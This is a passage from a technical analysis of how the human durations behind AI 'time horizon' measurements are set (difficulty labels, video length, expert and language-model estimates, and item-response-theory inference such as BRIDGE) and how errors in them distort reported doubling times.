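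A rough calculation suggests that this error is large enough. Tasks in the third band take 31 times as long as those in the first according to the labels (about five doublings), but 4 times as long according to the contractors' times (two doublings). If the number of doublings shrinks in that proportion across the whole scale, a doubling time of 70 days becomes about 170, which is longer than the doubling time on METR's own tasks. But the result depends heavily on the four short tasks. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 140 and 260 days.

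This kind of error affects doubling times more on benchmarks with a narrow range of durations. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that the longest tasks in its original suite were roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If the shortest tasks really took eight times as long as recorded, and the error shrank steadily towards the longest, the doubling time would increase by a factor of about 1.3. A similar error on SWE-bench Verified would increase it by a factor of about 2.5.

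The narrow range also makes it hard to estimate time horizons for newer models. METR (2026) used the same bands to calculate horizons for five models in a March study of whether open-source maintainers would accept AI-written fixes. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's own suite. Only 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified take more than an hour, and METR's sample had only 95 tasks of all lengths, so the 50% point is estimated from few tasks or none. METR warns that this makes these estimates less stable than its usual ones.

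The standard for success mattered even more. On the same tasks, with the same assumed durations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when a fix only had to pass the automated tests, and about 8 minutes when a maintainer also had to be willing to accept it.

### What else gets harder in the longer bands

Tasks with long estimates can also differ from the others in ways unrelated to time. SWE-bench grades a fix by running tests from the original repair, and some of these tests require details that the bug report never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for such tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best AI agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

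Aggarwal and Hu flagged harder tasks more often, which makes success fall more steeply from one band to the next. Suppose that 15% of short tasks and 50% of long ones had over-strict tests, and that duration itself had no effect on success. With the success rates above, agents would still solve 79% of the short tasks and only about 60% of the long ones, and an analyst would fit a curve to that difference and report a time horizon.

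The number of correct fixes that the tests reject is uncertain. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests and re-marked failed fixes, 61% of which then passed. They treat this as an upper limit because a looser test can also let a wrong fix through. METR had maintainers look at failed fixes for 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid fix. Those tasks weren't a random sample and covered only three code repositories.

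### Labels based on who failed

The annotators of SWE-bench Verified were at least asked about time, but on other benchmarks a question is labelled "hard" because models got it wrong. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a bilingual test on long documents, sorted models into three tiers by overall performance. It set aside still harder "extreme" questions, then labelled a remaining question hard if at most one model in the middle tier could answer it, and moderate if at most one in the lowest tier could.

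When difficulty labels are based on models' success rates, at least those models must succeed less often on hard questions than on moderate ones, even if every question would take a person ten minutes. An analyst who assigns 20 minutes to moderate questions and 2 hours to hard ones will get a smooth curve and a plausible time horizon, but the durations are invented, because the labels contain information only about difficulty.

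*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has a similar "Hard" group of 51 programming tasks, which its developers chose using model failures and expert audits. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. To express this difference in ability in hours, someone would have to find out how long those 51 tasks take people.

Labels based on how many people failed have the same problem. For example, 95% of people may fail a riddle that depends on one insight, while the rest solve it in three minutes, yet nearly everyone can finish two hours of routine bookkeeping. Difficulty and duration often rise together, so an analyst can sometimes convert one into the other. But the conversion is a guess unless the analyst first calibrates it on tasks that people have timed, as BRIDGE does in its predictions for SWE-bench Verified.

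*Ref-Long* (2025), a test of finding references in long texts, includes tasks that are hard for language models but quick for people. Two PhD students did 50 tasks from its Multi-Hard-24K setting, where each input is about 24,000 tokens long. They got most of them right and took 124 seconds per task on average, so the "Hard" label here corresponds to about two minutes of human work. The two language models in the comparison struggled with the same tasks.

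### Long inputs and long tasks

Those two minutes also show that the length of a text can be a poor predictor of how long people take. An input of 24,000 tokens is around 18,000 words, which would take about 75 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The students were about 36 times faster, presumably because they searched the text for what they needed.

Even when people have to read the whole input, the task may not be long in the sense that matters for a time horizon. METR gives the example of searching for needles in a haystack of 10 million words. One person would need about 700 hours to read it all, or four months of full-time work, but a thousand people could divide it up and finish in 42 minutes. METR treats it as many short tasks, like the thousand one-hour mathematics problems. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only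 someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, distinguishes a task's horizon, the number of steps it requires, from context length, the number of tokens a model can take in at once. METR instead measures horizon in human time. A task can require many steps but little text, or one step and a lot of text.

Video seems a better case for using length, since people usually have to watch at normal speed or close to it. But they can skip to the relevant scene, and they can answer several questions after watching once. *DataVista*, a benchmark of questions about videos that present data in charts, has about seven questions per video. For a video of the median length, 5.6 minutes, the viewing time per question is 5.6 minutes if the whole video is counted for each question, or 48 seconds if the time is divided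 among seven questions.

### How accuracy changes with length

Longer videos aren't consistently harder for models either. *DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on videos of up to 15 minutes. Each model received 50 still frames per video, first without subtitles and then with them.

| Model | Subtitles | Up to 3 minutes | 3–6 minutes | 6–9 minutes | Over 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
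| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 70.2% | 70.8% | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 71.4% | 74.9% | 73.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | No | 68.3% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 68.3% | 72.4% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 64.1% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 64.9% | 67.6% | 67.3% | 63.7% |

Some of the decline without subtitles may come from the fixed number of frames. Fifty frames sample a two-minute video every 2.4 seconds but a twelve-minute video only every 14 seconds, so a chart can appear and disappear between frames. Xie and colleagues describe a basketball video in which the sampled frames missed the table containing the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the question wrong from the frames and right from the full video.

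With subtitles, the accuracy gap between the shortest and longest videos shrinks to less than 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it grows slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a small gap produces an absurd time horizon. If we assume typical lengths of 2 minutes for the shortest group and 12 for the longest, and ignore lucky guesses, a curve through GPT-5's two results reaches 50% at a video length of 70 minutes without subtitles and more than 8,000 years with them.

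Other video benchmarks do show accuracy falling clearly as videos get longer. LongVideoBench has clips from 8 seconds to an hour long, and *HIMMEL* (2026), which presents a method for processing long videos, reports GPT-5.4's results on it for reference. Accuracy drops from 87.3% on clips of 8 to 15 seconds to 82.0%, 72.3% and finally 64.7% on videos of 10 to 60 minutes. A curve through the first and last groups has a slope of about 0.27 and reaches 50% at nearly four hours, well beyond the longest video. Because the slope is so gentle, the length at which GPT-5.4 succeeds 80% of the time is only about 80 seconds. The 80% and 50% time horizons therefore differ by a factor of about 170, compared with 4 to 6 on METR's tasks.

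*Moment-Video* (2026) has questions about events that last only a moment, and accuracy falls much more steeply as videos get longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answers 41% correctly for clips of 5 to 10 seconds, 29% for those of 20 to 60 seconds and 5% for videos over 3 minutes, although few videos are that long. It does no better on clips shorter than 5 seconds, so none of the groups contains the length at which it would score 50%. The same model scored 67% on the longest *DataVista* videos.

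The relationship between length and score can also vary by question type within a single benchmark. In *OmniCompass* (2026), all ten models compared scored lower on long videos than on short ones when they had to locate an event in time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, fell from 33.8% to 21.0%. The difference was less consistent on other types of question. The long videos also differed from the short ones in content, so length may not be the cause even where scores fell.

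A fairer experiment keeps the length fixed and varies something else. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) does this with synthetic texts of 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other recent models did quite well on several of the basic versions but failed badly as the questions got harder in other ways. Any proxy based on length would give all of these tasks the same duration.

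### The test a proxy must pass

Before calculating a time horizon from a proxy, an analyst should check that success falls clearly as the proxy rises. If it doesn't, no time horizon can be read from the data. The curve formula shows why, since an error in the measured odds of success changes the time horizon by

factor in time horizon = (factor in odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the measured odds are 20% too high. With a slope of 1, the time horizon is also 20% too high. With the slope of 0.27 from LongVideoBench, it is twice the correct value, and with GPT-5's slope of about 0.036 on *DataVista* with subtitles, it is more than 150 times the correct value.

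The model's success rate should fall from short tasks to long ones by more than chance would produce. If a model solves 70 of 100 short tasks and 60 of 100 long ones, the difference is only 1.5 times its standard error, and the true slope could be zero. The groups' success rates should also lie on both sides of 50%, or the estimated time horizon will depend on how far the analyst extends the curve.

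A proxy can pass this test for the wrong reason. Labels based on model failures always pass, so labelers must work without seeing the results. Overly strict tests or missing video frames can also produce a fall that has little to do with duration. Even when the fall is steep and genuine, converting the proxy to hours still requires some human timings, such as those for the six tasks that revealed the error in SWE-bench Verified's shortest band.

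Some plausible proxies for task length don't correlate with models' success rates. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, includes the price clients paid for each job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, according to METR's January note, whose author still doesn't know why. Without that correlation, prices can't give a time horizon, even if they closely follow engineers' hours.

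## Durations estimated by experts and by language models

When a task has no time limit, informative label or useful price, an analyst can ask an expert or a language model how long it would take a person. METR's researchers estimate durations for tasks that nobody has completed while being timed, and Lyptus Research asked security professionals for estimates. Other analysts ask language models. Every estimate depends on what kind of person the estimator imagines doing the task.

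### What the estimator is asked

A request for an estimate has to describe the person doing the task and the resources they have. Most requests also include reference points, such as typical times for trivial and very complex tasks, to keep the estimates on one scale. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala et al., 2026) includes the prompts used to get durations from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. These durations served as a comparison for the paper's own method, which infers a task's duration from which models succeed at it. The table shows these prompts beside OpenAI's instructions to human annotators and the prompt for WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark.

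| Tasks and estimator | Imagined person | Knowledge and tools | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, human annotators | Experienced engineer | A few hours spent getting to know the code | Four time bands with descriptions |
| SWE-bench Verified, language models | Experienced engineer | Moderate familiarity with the code, no AI help | The same bands, but starting at 5 minutes |
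| Cybench, language models | Someone who has entered several hacking contests | Standard hacking tools, no AI help | Six bands, from 5 minutes to over 10 hours |
| WeirdML, language models | Median machine-learning researcher | Internet, a graphics chip, five submissions, no AI help | Programs that earned various scores, without times |

METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors showed that familiarity alone can change a duration by a factor of 5 to 18. METR also let its RE-Bench participants use language models, while all three prompts in the table rule out such help. Allowing AI help would shorten the human durations and therefore the AI's time horizon, even if the AI's results stayed the same.

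The reference points in a prompt can distort a model's estimates. The lowest one in the SWE-bench prompt is 5 to 15 minutes for a trivial fix, whereas Kwa and colleagues used 3.9 minutes for the shortest band. Liu and colleagues also told the models to lean slightly high when unsure, because engineers typically underestimate how long tasks take. Both choices push up the estimates for short tasks.

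Estimators also work from different information. OpenAI's annotators had read the correct fix, but the language models were given only the bug report, and it can be hard to tell from that whether the repair needs one line or changes to five files.

### How far off experts are

METR's researchers sometimes consult an expert before they estimate a duration. METR also uses times from quality-assurance tests, in which someone works through a task to check it.

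METR tested the accuracy of researchers' time estimates by comparing them with how long contractors later took to complete the same tasks. In its March 2026 analysis, 80% of estimates fell within a factor of 4 of the true duration, which METR approximates by the average of the contractors' times. Single timed attempts were closer, with 80% falling within a factor of about 3.

On a logarithmic scale, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.05 for an estimate and 0.78 for a timed attempt. If the errors are independent, one timed attempt gives about as much information as 1.8 estimates. The average of three successful attempts is much more accurate than either, and 80% of such averages are within a factor of 1.8 of the true duration.

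An expert's guess is therefore not much worse than timing one person on the task. But METR could only check estimates for tasks that someone completed, and it needs estimates most for tasks that nobody completed or agreed to try. Those tasks are probably longer and harder to judge, so the error on them may be larger than a factor of 4.

Overestimates and underestimates of task duration partly cancel. Suppose a model's true slope is 1 and every duration is an estimate with METR's typical error. If the true durations scatter evenly around the estimates, the fitted slope falls to about 0.84. The 50% time horizon stays the same, but the 80% time horizon shrinks by about a quarter.

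The longest durations in any noisy list are disproportionately overestimates, so the errors don't cancel among the longest tasks. If ten tasks each take 8 hours, errors of this size will typically make the highest of the ten estimates about 40 hours, and a model that solves that task will appear to have done 40 hours of work. This inflates the time horizons of models near the top of the range.

METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the durations, recording how time horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the time horizon by 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. For models older than Claude Opus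 4.5, the correction hardly changed the 50% time horizon, so noisy durations may also make recent progress look faster than it was.

When METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, recent models' time horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. This suggests that the long time horizons aren't due to a few extreme overestimates of task length.

Errors in task durations affect time horizons more when they are all in the same direction. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the margins of error on time horizons by only 14%. But if all the durations are too long, or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every time horizon changes by a factor of 2.3.

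Such shared errors matter more as METR's tasks get longer. In March 2026, Cotra noted that the durations of METR's longest tasks were more likely to be guesses than those of its shorter tasks. Faisal reports that most human times in the suite for the November 2026 update are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and human timing in an appendix to that update. Averaging over many tasks would largely cancel independent errors, but not a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate week-long work, which METR can detect only if people finish some of those tasks.

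### WeirdML's estimated time horizons

WeirdML's creator could not afford to time people, so every duration is a language model's estimate. The benchmark has 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one of them, a model gets 1,000 sets of 512 points. Some points in each set trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape and runs within two minutes.

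Because the tasks have graded scores, the creator set thresholds of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% for each task. A run that scores 80% succeeds at the first three and fails at the last two. This gives 85 combinations of task and threshold, each of which needs a human duration.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long the median researcher would need to reach each threshold. The prompts described the task and the researcher's equipment in detail. They also included programs that language models had written for the task, with each program's output and score. The scores were spaced ten percentage points apart where the creator had such programs.

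The creator then fitted time horizons for ten successive leading models, most of which had attempted each task five times. The time horizon rose from about 24 minutes for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval: 3.8 to 5.8 months).

That interval comes from resampling the 17 tasks at random, so it accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, but not for the possibility that all four estimators are wrong in the same direction. The estimators sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually gave the shortest times. The creator paired every result with all four estimates, which spreads the data along the time axis. This probably makes the fitted curves too flat but should have little effect on the 50% point.

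The only human check covers three tasks. Before looking at the models' answers, the creator estimated how long a person would need to reach each threshold. The models' estimates were 3 times as long as the creator's at the 25% threshold, rising to 8 times as long at 95%. The creator thinks the models' estimates don't account for how inventive people can be when they have weeks to work. For example, a researcher could label data by hand, or work out how the data were generated and simulate more. The prompt's instruction to give a very large number if a threshold seemed out of reach may also have raised the models' estimates.

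When the creator adjusted all the durations to match these human estimates, time horizons fell by a factor of 3 to 8. The doubling time lengthened to 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.4 to 6.8, because the adjustment shortens long durations more than short ones. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon would drop to between 5 and 13 hours, which is consistent with METR's estimate of about 12 hours. The creator thinks the match with METR's results is probably a coincidence.

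The human estimates could also be wrong. Someone who designed a task knows which approaches work and may underestimate how long others would need to find them. The true durations may lie between the two sets of estimates, and three tasks are too few to show where.

### Why easy and hard thresholds gave different time horizons

If the time humans need for a task fully captured its difficulty, a model would have the same time horizon at every threshold. The creator tested this with GPT-5, fitting one curve to the 25% and 50% thresholds, another to 70%, and a third to 90% and 95%. The time horizon was shorter at higher thresholds.

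A likely reason is that people can spend the same time on very different kinds of work. Reaching 50% on one task may require a lot of routine code, which a language model writes quickly and well. Reaching 95% on another may require little code but a clever idea and some trial and error. Both could take a person ten hours, yet GPT-5 would be much more likely to succeed at the first.

The fitting method may explain part of the gap. GPT-5 passed nearly all the low thresholds and failed nearly all the high ones, so neither group has much data near a 50% success rate. The fit therefore has to place the time horizon for low thresholds near or beyond the longest durations, and the one for high thresholds near or below the shortest. But GPT-5's raw success rates also differed between the groups, so the fitting method can't explain the whole gap.

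Overestimated durations can't explain the gap either. If the language models overestimated the time needed to reach the high thresholds, GPT-5's time horizon on them is too long, and correcting it widens the gap, as happened when the creator applied the human estimates.

The unadjusted estimates therefore give more consistent curves, but this may not mean they are more accurate. The estimators had seen what language models' programs looked like at each score, so their answers may partly reflect how hard the tasks are for language models. If so, the curves would agree better even if the human durations were wrong. Labels based on model failures have the same flaw.

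### Language models' estimates against known times

Liu and colleagues compared language models' estimates with human first-solve times on Cybench and with the annotators' time bands on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ordered the tasks roughly correctly, but their estimates were consistently longer than the first-solve times.

This doesn't show that the models overestimate how long a typical solver takes, because the prompt describes one experienced person working alone, while a first-solve time is that of the fastest entrant, often a team. If solvers' times vary as much as those of METR's contractors, then with 10 to 100 solvers, even a perfect estimate of the typical time would be 4 to 8 times the first-solve time.

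On SWE-bench Verified, both models' estimates fell in a narrow range and barely differed between the longer bands. The labels are also estimates, and the annotators probably underestimated how long many of the easy tasks take, so even an accurate estimator would have disagreed with some labels. Labeling errors are less likely to explain the models' failure to separate the longer bands, because the few human timings for the 1-to-4-hour band agreed with its label.

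A formula can describe how much an estimator squeezes the scale:

estimate = a × (actual time)^c

If c is 1, the estimates rise in proportion to the actual times, and a is the factor by which they are too high or too low. If c is 0, every task gets the same estimate. If c is 0.5, a task that takes 64 times as long as another gets an estimate only 8 times as long.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured c for AI agents' forecasts of their own running time. These forecasts are easier to check than estimates of human time because the agent can do the task. In an early experiment on rewriting existing programs, c was 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Both models predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the tasks took.

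Newer models did much better on a broader set of 222 tasks. The exponent was 0.89 for both Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this improvement may come from the tasks, which ranged from exam questions to research projects that take days, making them easier to tell apart by length. Individual forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high.

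These results are encouraging, but estimating how long people take is a different skill. A model may learn how long its own tool calls take from timestamps in its training data, which has no comparable record of how long a person spent thinking about a bug.

### How wording changes an estimate

In a preliminary study of 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take, varying whether the question was about "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer.

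Smaller changes in wording had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the average estimate by 11% for Fable 5 and 7% for Sol. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed it by 3% for each model.

The gap between the models' estimates of human and AI time also grew with task length. The two were about equal on short tasks, but on the longest tasks the AI estimate was roughly a tenth of the human one. Long tasks will therefore look too short if a prompt doesn't specify whose time it means and the model estimates its own. There were exceptions, such as operating desktop software, where both models predicted that a human expert would do better.

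An extreme case was rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a human, which is about two years of full-time work. Sol's estimates were 240 and 250,000 minutes. When asked how long a human would take, the models occasionally named the person who originally did the work. Those estimates may reflect how long the project took its inventor, although a skilled programmer could need much less time to copy a finished program.

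Synonyms had little effect on the estimates, which shows that they are stable. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had no human timings to compare them with, so they could not test whether the estimates are also accurate. The substituted wordings also did not specify how well the person knows the project. An estimator that gave the same answer for a maintainer and a newcomer would be consistent but wrong about at least one of them.

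### Cheap estimates and a few timings

Language models' main advantage is cost. Timing people on a single week-long task can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but a language model can estimate how long every task in a benchmark takes for very little. It can also use the same description of the imagined person for every task, whereas annotators bring their own experience to each one.

Consistent estimates are particularly useful for trends, because overestimating every duration by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. But the human estimates for WeirdML suggest that the error grows with task length. Adding estimates from more models helps only if their errors are independent, and models trained on much the same text may make similar errors.

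Language models' estimates of task durations will probably improve as the models do, and WeirdML's creator expects such estimates to replace more human experiments. Measuring that improvement still requires human times, but published timings can end up in training data, so a model may score well on a test of its estimates because it has memorized the timings.

A few new, private timings would help a lot. Suppose an analyst times one successful human completion of each of ten tasks, five that a language model estimates at 15 minutes and five that it estimates at 16 hours. If the model's errors are as large as those of METR's researchers, the analyst could estimate the model's average bias to within a factor of about 1.5 (one standard error) and the exponent c to within about 0.2.

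If the estimates are right on average, the successful attempts would take about 81 hours and cost about $12,000 at a mid-level Google engineer's rate, plus the cost of failures. They would be enough to detect severe squeezing, such as an exponent of 0.5, but not a smaller distortion like WeirdML's, where the human estimates lengthen the doubling time by about a fifth. Detecting that reliably would take about sixty timings.

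## Durations inferred from which models succeed

An analyst can also infer durations from which models solve a task, without asking anyone for an estimate. On METR's suite, the tasks that only the strongest models complete are mostly the ones that take people longest. In BRIDGE, presented at ICML in 2026, Liu and colleagues used this relationship to assign human durations to tasks that nobody had timed.

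### From successes to hours

The method starts with a large grid of successes and failures, with a row for each model and a column for each task. Liu and colleagues combined METR's 170 original tasks with four other benchmarks and reduced every result to a success or failure.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Software, research and reasoning tasks | Succeeding in at least half of the runs |
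| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | Passing the tests |
| MLE-bench | 38 past contests from the data-science site Kaggle | Three separate tasks per contest: a valid entry, an above-median score, a medal |
| GDPval | Professional work from 44 occupations | At least 4 out of 5 from a language model acting as judge |
| Cybench | Hacking-contest problems | Finding the flag |

The test-takers are more than 40 models and over 100 coding agents from the public SWE-bench leaderboard. Most of those agents attempted only SWE-bench Verified, and 51% of the grid's cells have results.

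Next, the analyst fits the two-parameter model of item response theory:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability, and the two parameters are the task's difficulty b and its slope a. A fitting program searches for the values of all three that best fit the whole grid. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, its chance is 98% when a is 4 and 73% when a is 1.

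These difficulties have no natural unit. To supply one, Liu and colleagues took METR's tasks, whose human durations they knew, and fitted a straight line:

ln t = c + kb

Each unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so the slope k is about 0.82. If a task of difficulty 0 takes 30 minutes, one of difficulty 2 takes about two and a half hours. The same line gives an estimated duration for every task outside METR's suite. It also converts a model's ability θ into a time horizon, because the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty b equals θ.

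If no model has solved a task, the results alone can't give it a finite difficulty, b, because a higher b always makes the failures more probable. The analyst has to either add an assumption about how hard tasks usually are or leave the task out, as Liu and colleagues did with the Cybench problems that every model failed. Long tasks are the most likely to go unsolved, so the method fails just beyond what current models can do, where new durations would be most useful.

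### How close the durations are to human times

On METR's tasks, the line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (an R² of 0.81). Even with an R² this high, errors on single tasks can be large, because the tasks range from 1 second to 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the typical error for a single task would be a factor of 4.3. Guesses by METR's researchers were more accurate, with a typical error of a factor of 2.9.

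Errors of that size matter more when a benchmark's tasks are similar in length. Nine in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks belong to the two shortest time bands, and Liu and colleagues placed only 41.6% of all tasks in the band that the annotators had chosen. They got 77% of the tasks in the shortest band right, but only 18% of those in the next band (15 minutes to 1 hour). Putting every task in that second band would have been right for 52% of tasks. The inferred durations contain some information about the order of the tasks, and they were more accurate than the language models' estimates, which were right for 36.0% of tasks (Gemini 3 Pro) and 6.6% (GPT-5.2).

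BRIDGE's durations cluster around 4 to 15 minutes and are often shorter than the annotators' labels. Annotator mistakes probably don't explain this, because the few contractor times suggest that the labels are themselves too short for easy tasks. Perhaps these bugs are unusually easy for models, because the fixes are public and developers tune their agents to this benchmark. BRIDGE infers durations from which models succeed, so anything that makes a task easier for models also shortens its estimate of how long people would take.

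The results on Cybench look much better. Of the 40 problems, 13 remained, and 12 of those had an inferred duration between half and double the first-solve time. That is 92.3%, compared with 38% for Gemini 3 Pro's estimates and 8% for GPT-5.2's. But the R² was only 0.45, so the errors were still about three quarters as large as they would be if every estimate were the average time. The two figures are compatible because the 13 problems cover a fairly narrow range, from minutes to a few hours, and R² weights large errors heavily.

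The close match is also a little odd because the line comes from METR's contractors, so the inferred durations should be those of a typical professional, who might need 4 to 8 times as long as the fastest solver. If so, the inferred Cybench durations are several times too short, and models are better at hacking, relative to people, than at METR's software tasks, which is the opposite of what Peters suspected. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have refused hacking requests, but refusals count as failures, so they would make the problems look longer.

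There were no exact human times for MLE-bench or GDPval, so the inferred durations could only be checked for plausibility. For MLE-bench, the inferred time to win a Kaggle medal is mostly between 4 and 64 hours, much longer than the time to submit a valid entry. But every medal-winning entry is also valid, so medals would look harder however long people took. For GDPval, the durations cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for tasks that experienced professionals designed to reflect their own jobs. The judge that graded the models' answers had no expert's answer to compare them with, and a lenient judge would make the inferred durations too short.

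### The time horizons that result

Liu and colleagues charted the best model from each two-month period and found that the time horizon doubled about every 6 months, reaching roughly two hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 6.8 months for 2019 to 2025 and 4.7 months for models from 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which fits another item response model to the newer Time Horizon 1.1 data, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months.

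BRIDGE uses METR's tasks and timings to fit the line that converts ability into hours, although Liu and colleagues call their result an independent reproduction of METR's trend. If METR's durations were all twice as long as they should be, BRIDGE's would be too. The method's practical advantage is that it covers models METR hasn't tested. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public records of 62 AI systems and found no METR time horizon for any of the 35 with downloadable weights. BRIDGE's grid includes several such models, including Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3.

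The way the line is fitted also makes progress look slower. Predictions from a regression line vary less than the true values do, so the ratio between two tasks' predicted durations is, on average, the true ratio raised to the power R². On METR's tasks, R² is 0.81, so a task that really takes 64 times as long as another gets a predicted duration only 29 times as long on average. METR's procedure predicts success from human time instead, and doesn't compress time horizons in this way. If the scatter around the line is symmetrical and the tasks have similar slopes, a doubling time of 6 months in BRIDGE corresponds to about 4.9 months under METR's procedure. The compression may also help explain why BRIDGE's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 (2 hours) is lower than METR's estimate for GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes), even though BRIDGE ranks GPT-5 below Claude Opus 4.5.

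At 80% success, BRIDGE's time horizon for the best models is about 40 minutes, a third of its time horizon at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% one, which would make BRIDGE's 20 to 30 minutes. The gap is smaller in BRIDGE because it infers durations from the models' own results. Those durations reflect whatever makes a task hard for models, including difficulties that human times don't capture, so success falls more sharply with inferred duration than it would with real human times. An 80% time horizon from BRIDGE is therefore probably too long.

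### A scale held together by a few models

For one line to apply to five benchmarks, all their difficulties must be on the same scale. Models that attempted more than one benchmark connect them, but Liu and colleagues' published list of models shows that few connect the others to METR's suite. Only 14 models have results on METR's tasks, none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Six of the 14 also attempted SWE-bench Verified, and one, GPT-4o, attempted Cybench. None attempted GDPval or MLE-bench, so those two connect to METR's timings only through other benchmarks.

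If the six shared models were one unit of ability better at SWE-bench Verified than at METR's tasks, every SWE-bench task would look one unit too easy, and its inferred duration would be too short by a factor of 2.26. Much of this error would carry over to GDPval and MLE-bench.

Costa examined a simpler link, between METR's original suite and Time Horizon 1.1, using seven models that METR had measured on both. A doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (95% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.6). Even a revision by the same organisation, with many of the same tasks, appears to have stretched the scale. Costa calculates that seven models are enough to reliably detect a stretch only if it is about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models. These sample sizes don't apply directly to BRIDGE, which uses results on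 individual tasks, but its six shared models are still a small sample.

The statistics may also be less reliable for AI benchmarks, which have many questions and few test-takers, whereas a school test may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters by simulating results from the question parameters and ability distributions of six benchmarks. They then checked how reliably four common fitting tools estimated those parameters and abilities. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable question difficulties and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

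In BRIDGE's data, only nine models attempted Cybench, so each problem's difficulty depends on at most nine successes or failures. SWE-bench has many more agents, but dozens of them run on versions of the same few Claude and GPT models, so their abilities probably form clusters. Liu and colleagues use a Bayesian method, which keeps estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce, but does so by relying more on prior assumptions.

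Difficulty can shift even when the content of a question stays the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated versions of two benchmarks, using about 100 models on each, and finds that the estimates don't carry over uniformly across languages. The simplest version of item response theory, which estimates only a difficulty for each question and no separate slope, was the most reliable. If translation alone can change a question's parameters, a line fitted to software tasks may not hold for legal or medical ones.

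### One ability means one time horizon

Even with unlimited data, BRIDGE could not show that a field is harder for AI than for people. It gives each model a single ability score and uses one line to convert that score into hours, so a model's time horizon is the same in every field.

Suppose models are much worse at law than at software, so that a one-hour legal task is as hard for every model as an eight-hour software task. A model with a two-hour time horizon in software then has a 15-minute horizon in law. In the table, this model's ability is 0 and every task's slope is 1.

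| Task | Actual human time | Difficulty | Model's chance | Duration from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 hour | −0.85 | 70% | 1 hour |
| Software | 8 hours | 1.70 | 15% | 8 hours |
| Law | 15 minutes | 0 | 50% | 2 hours |
| Law | 1 hour | 1.70 | 15% | 8 hours |

The model fails most one-hour legal tasks, so the analyst concludes that they take people eight hours. Every estimated legal duration is eight times too long, so the model's time horizon in law appears to be two hours, the same as in software.

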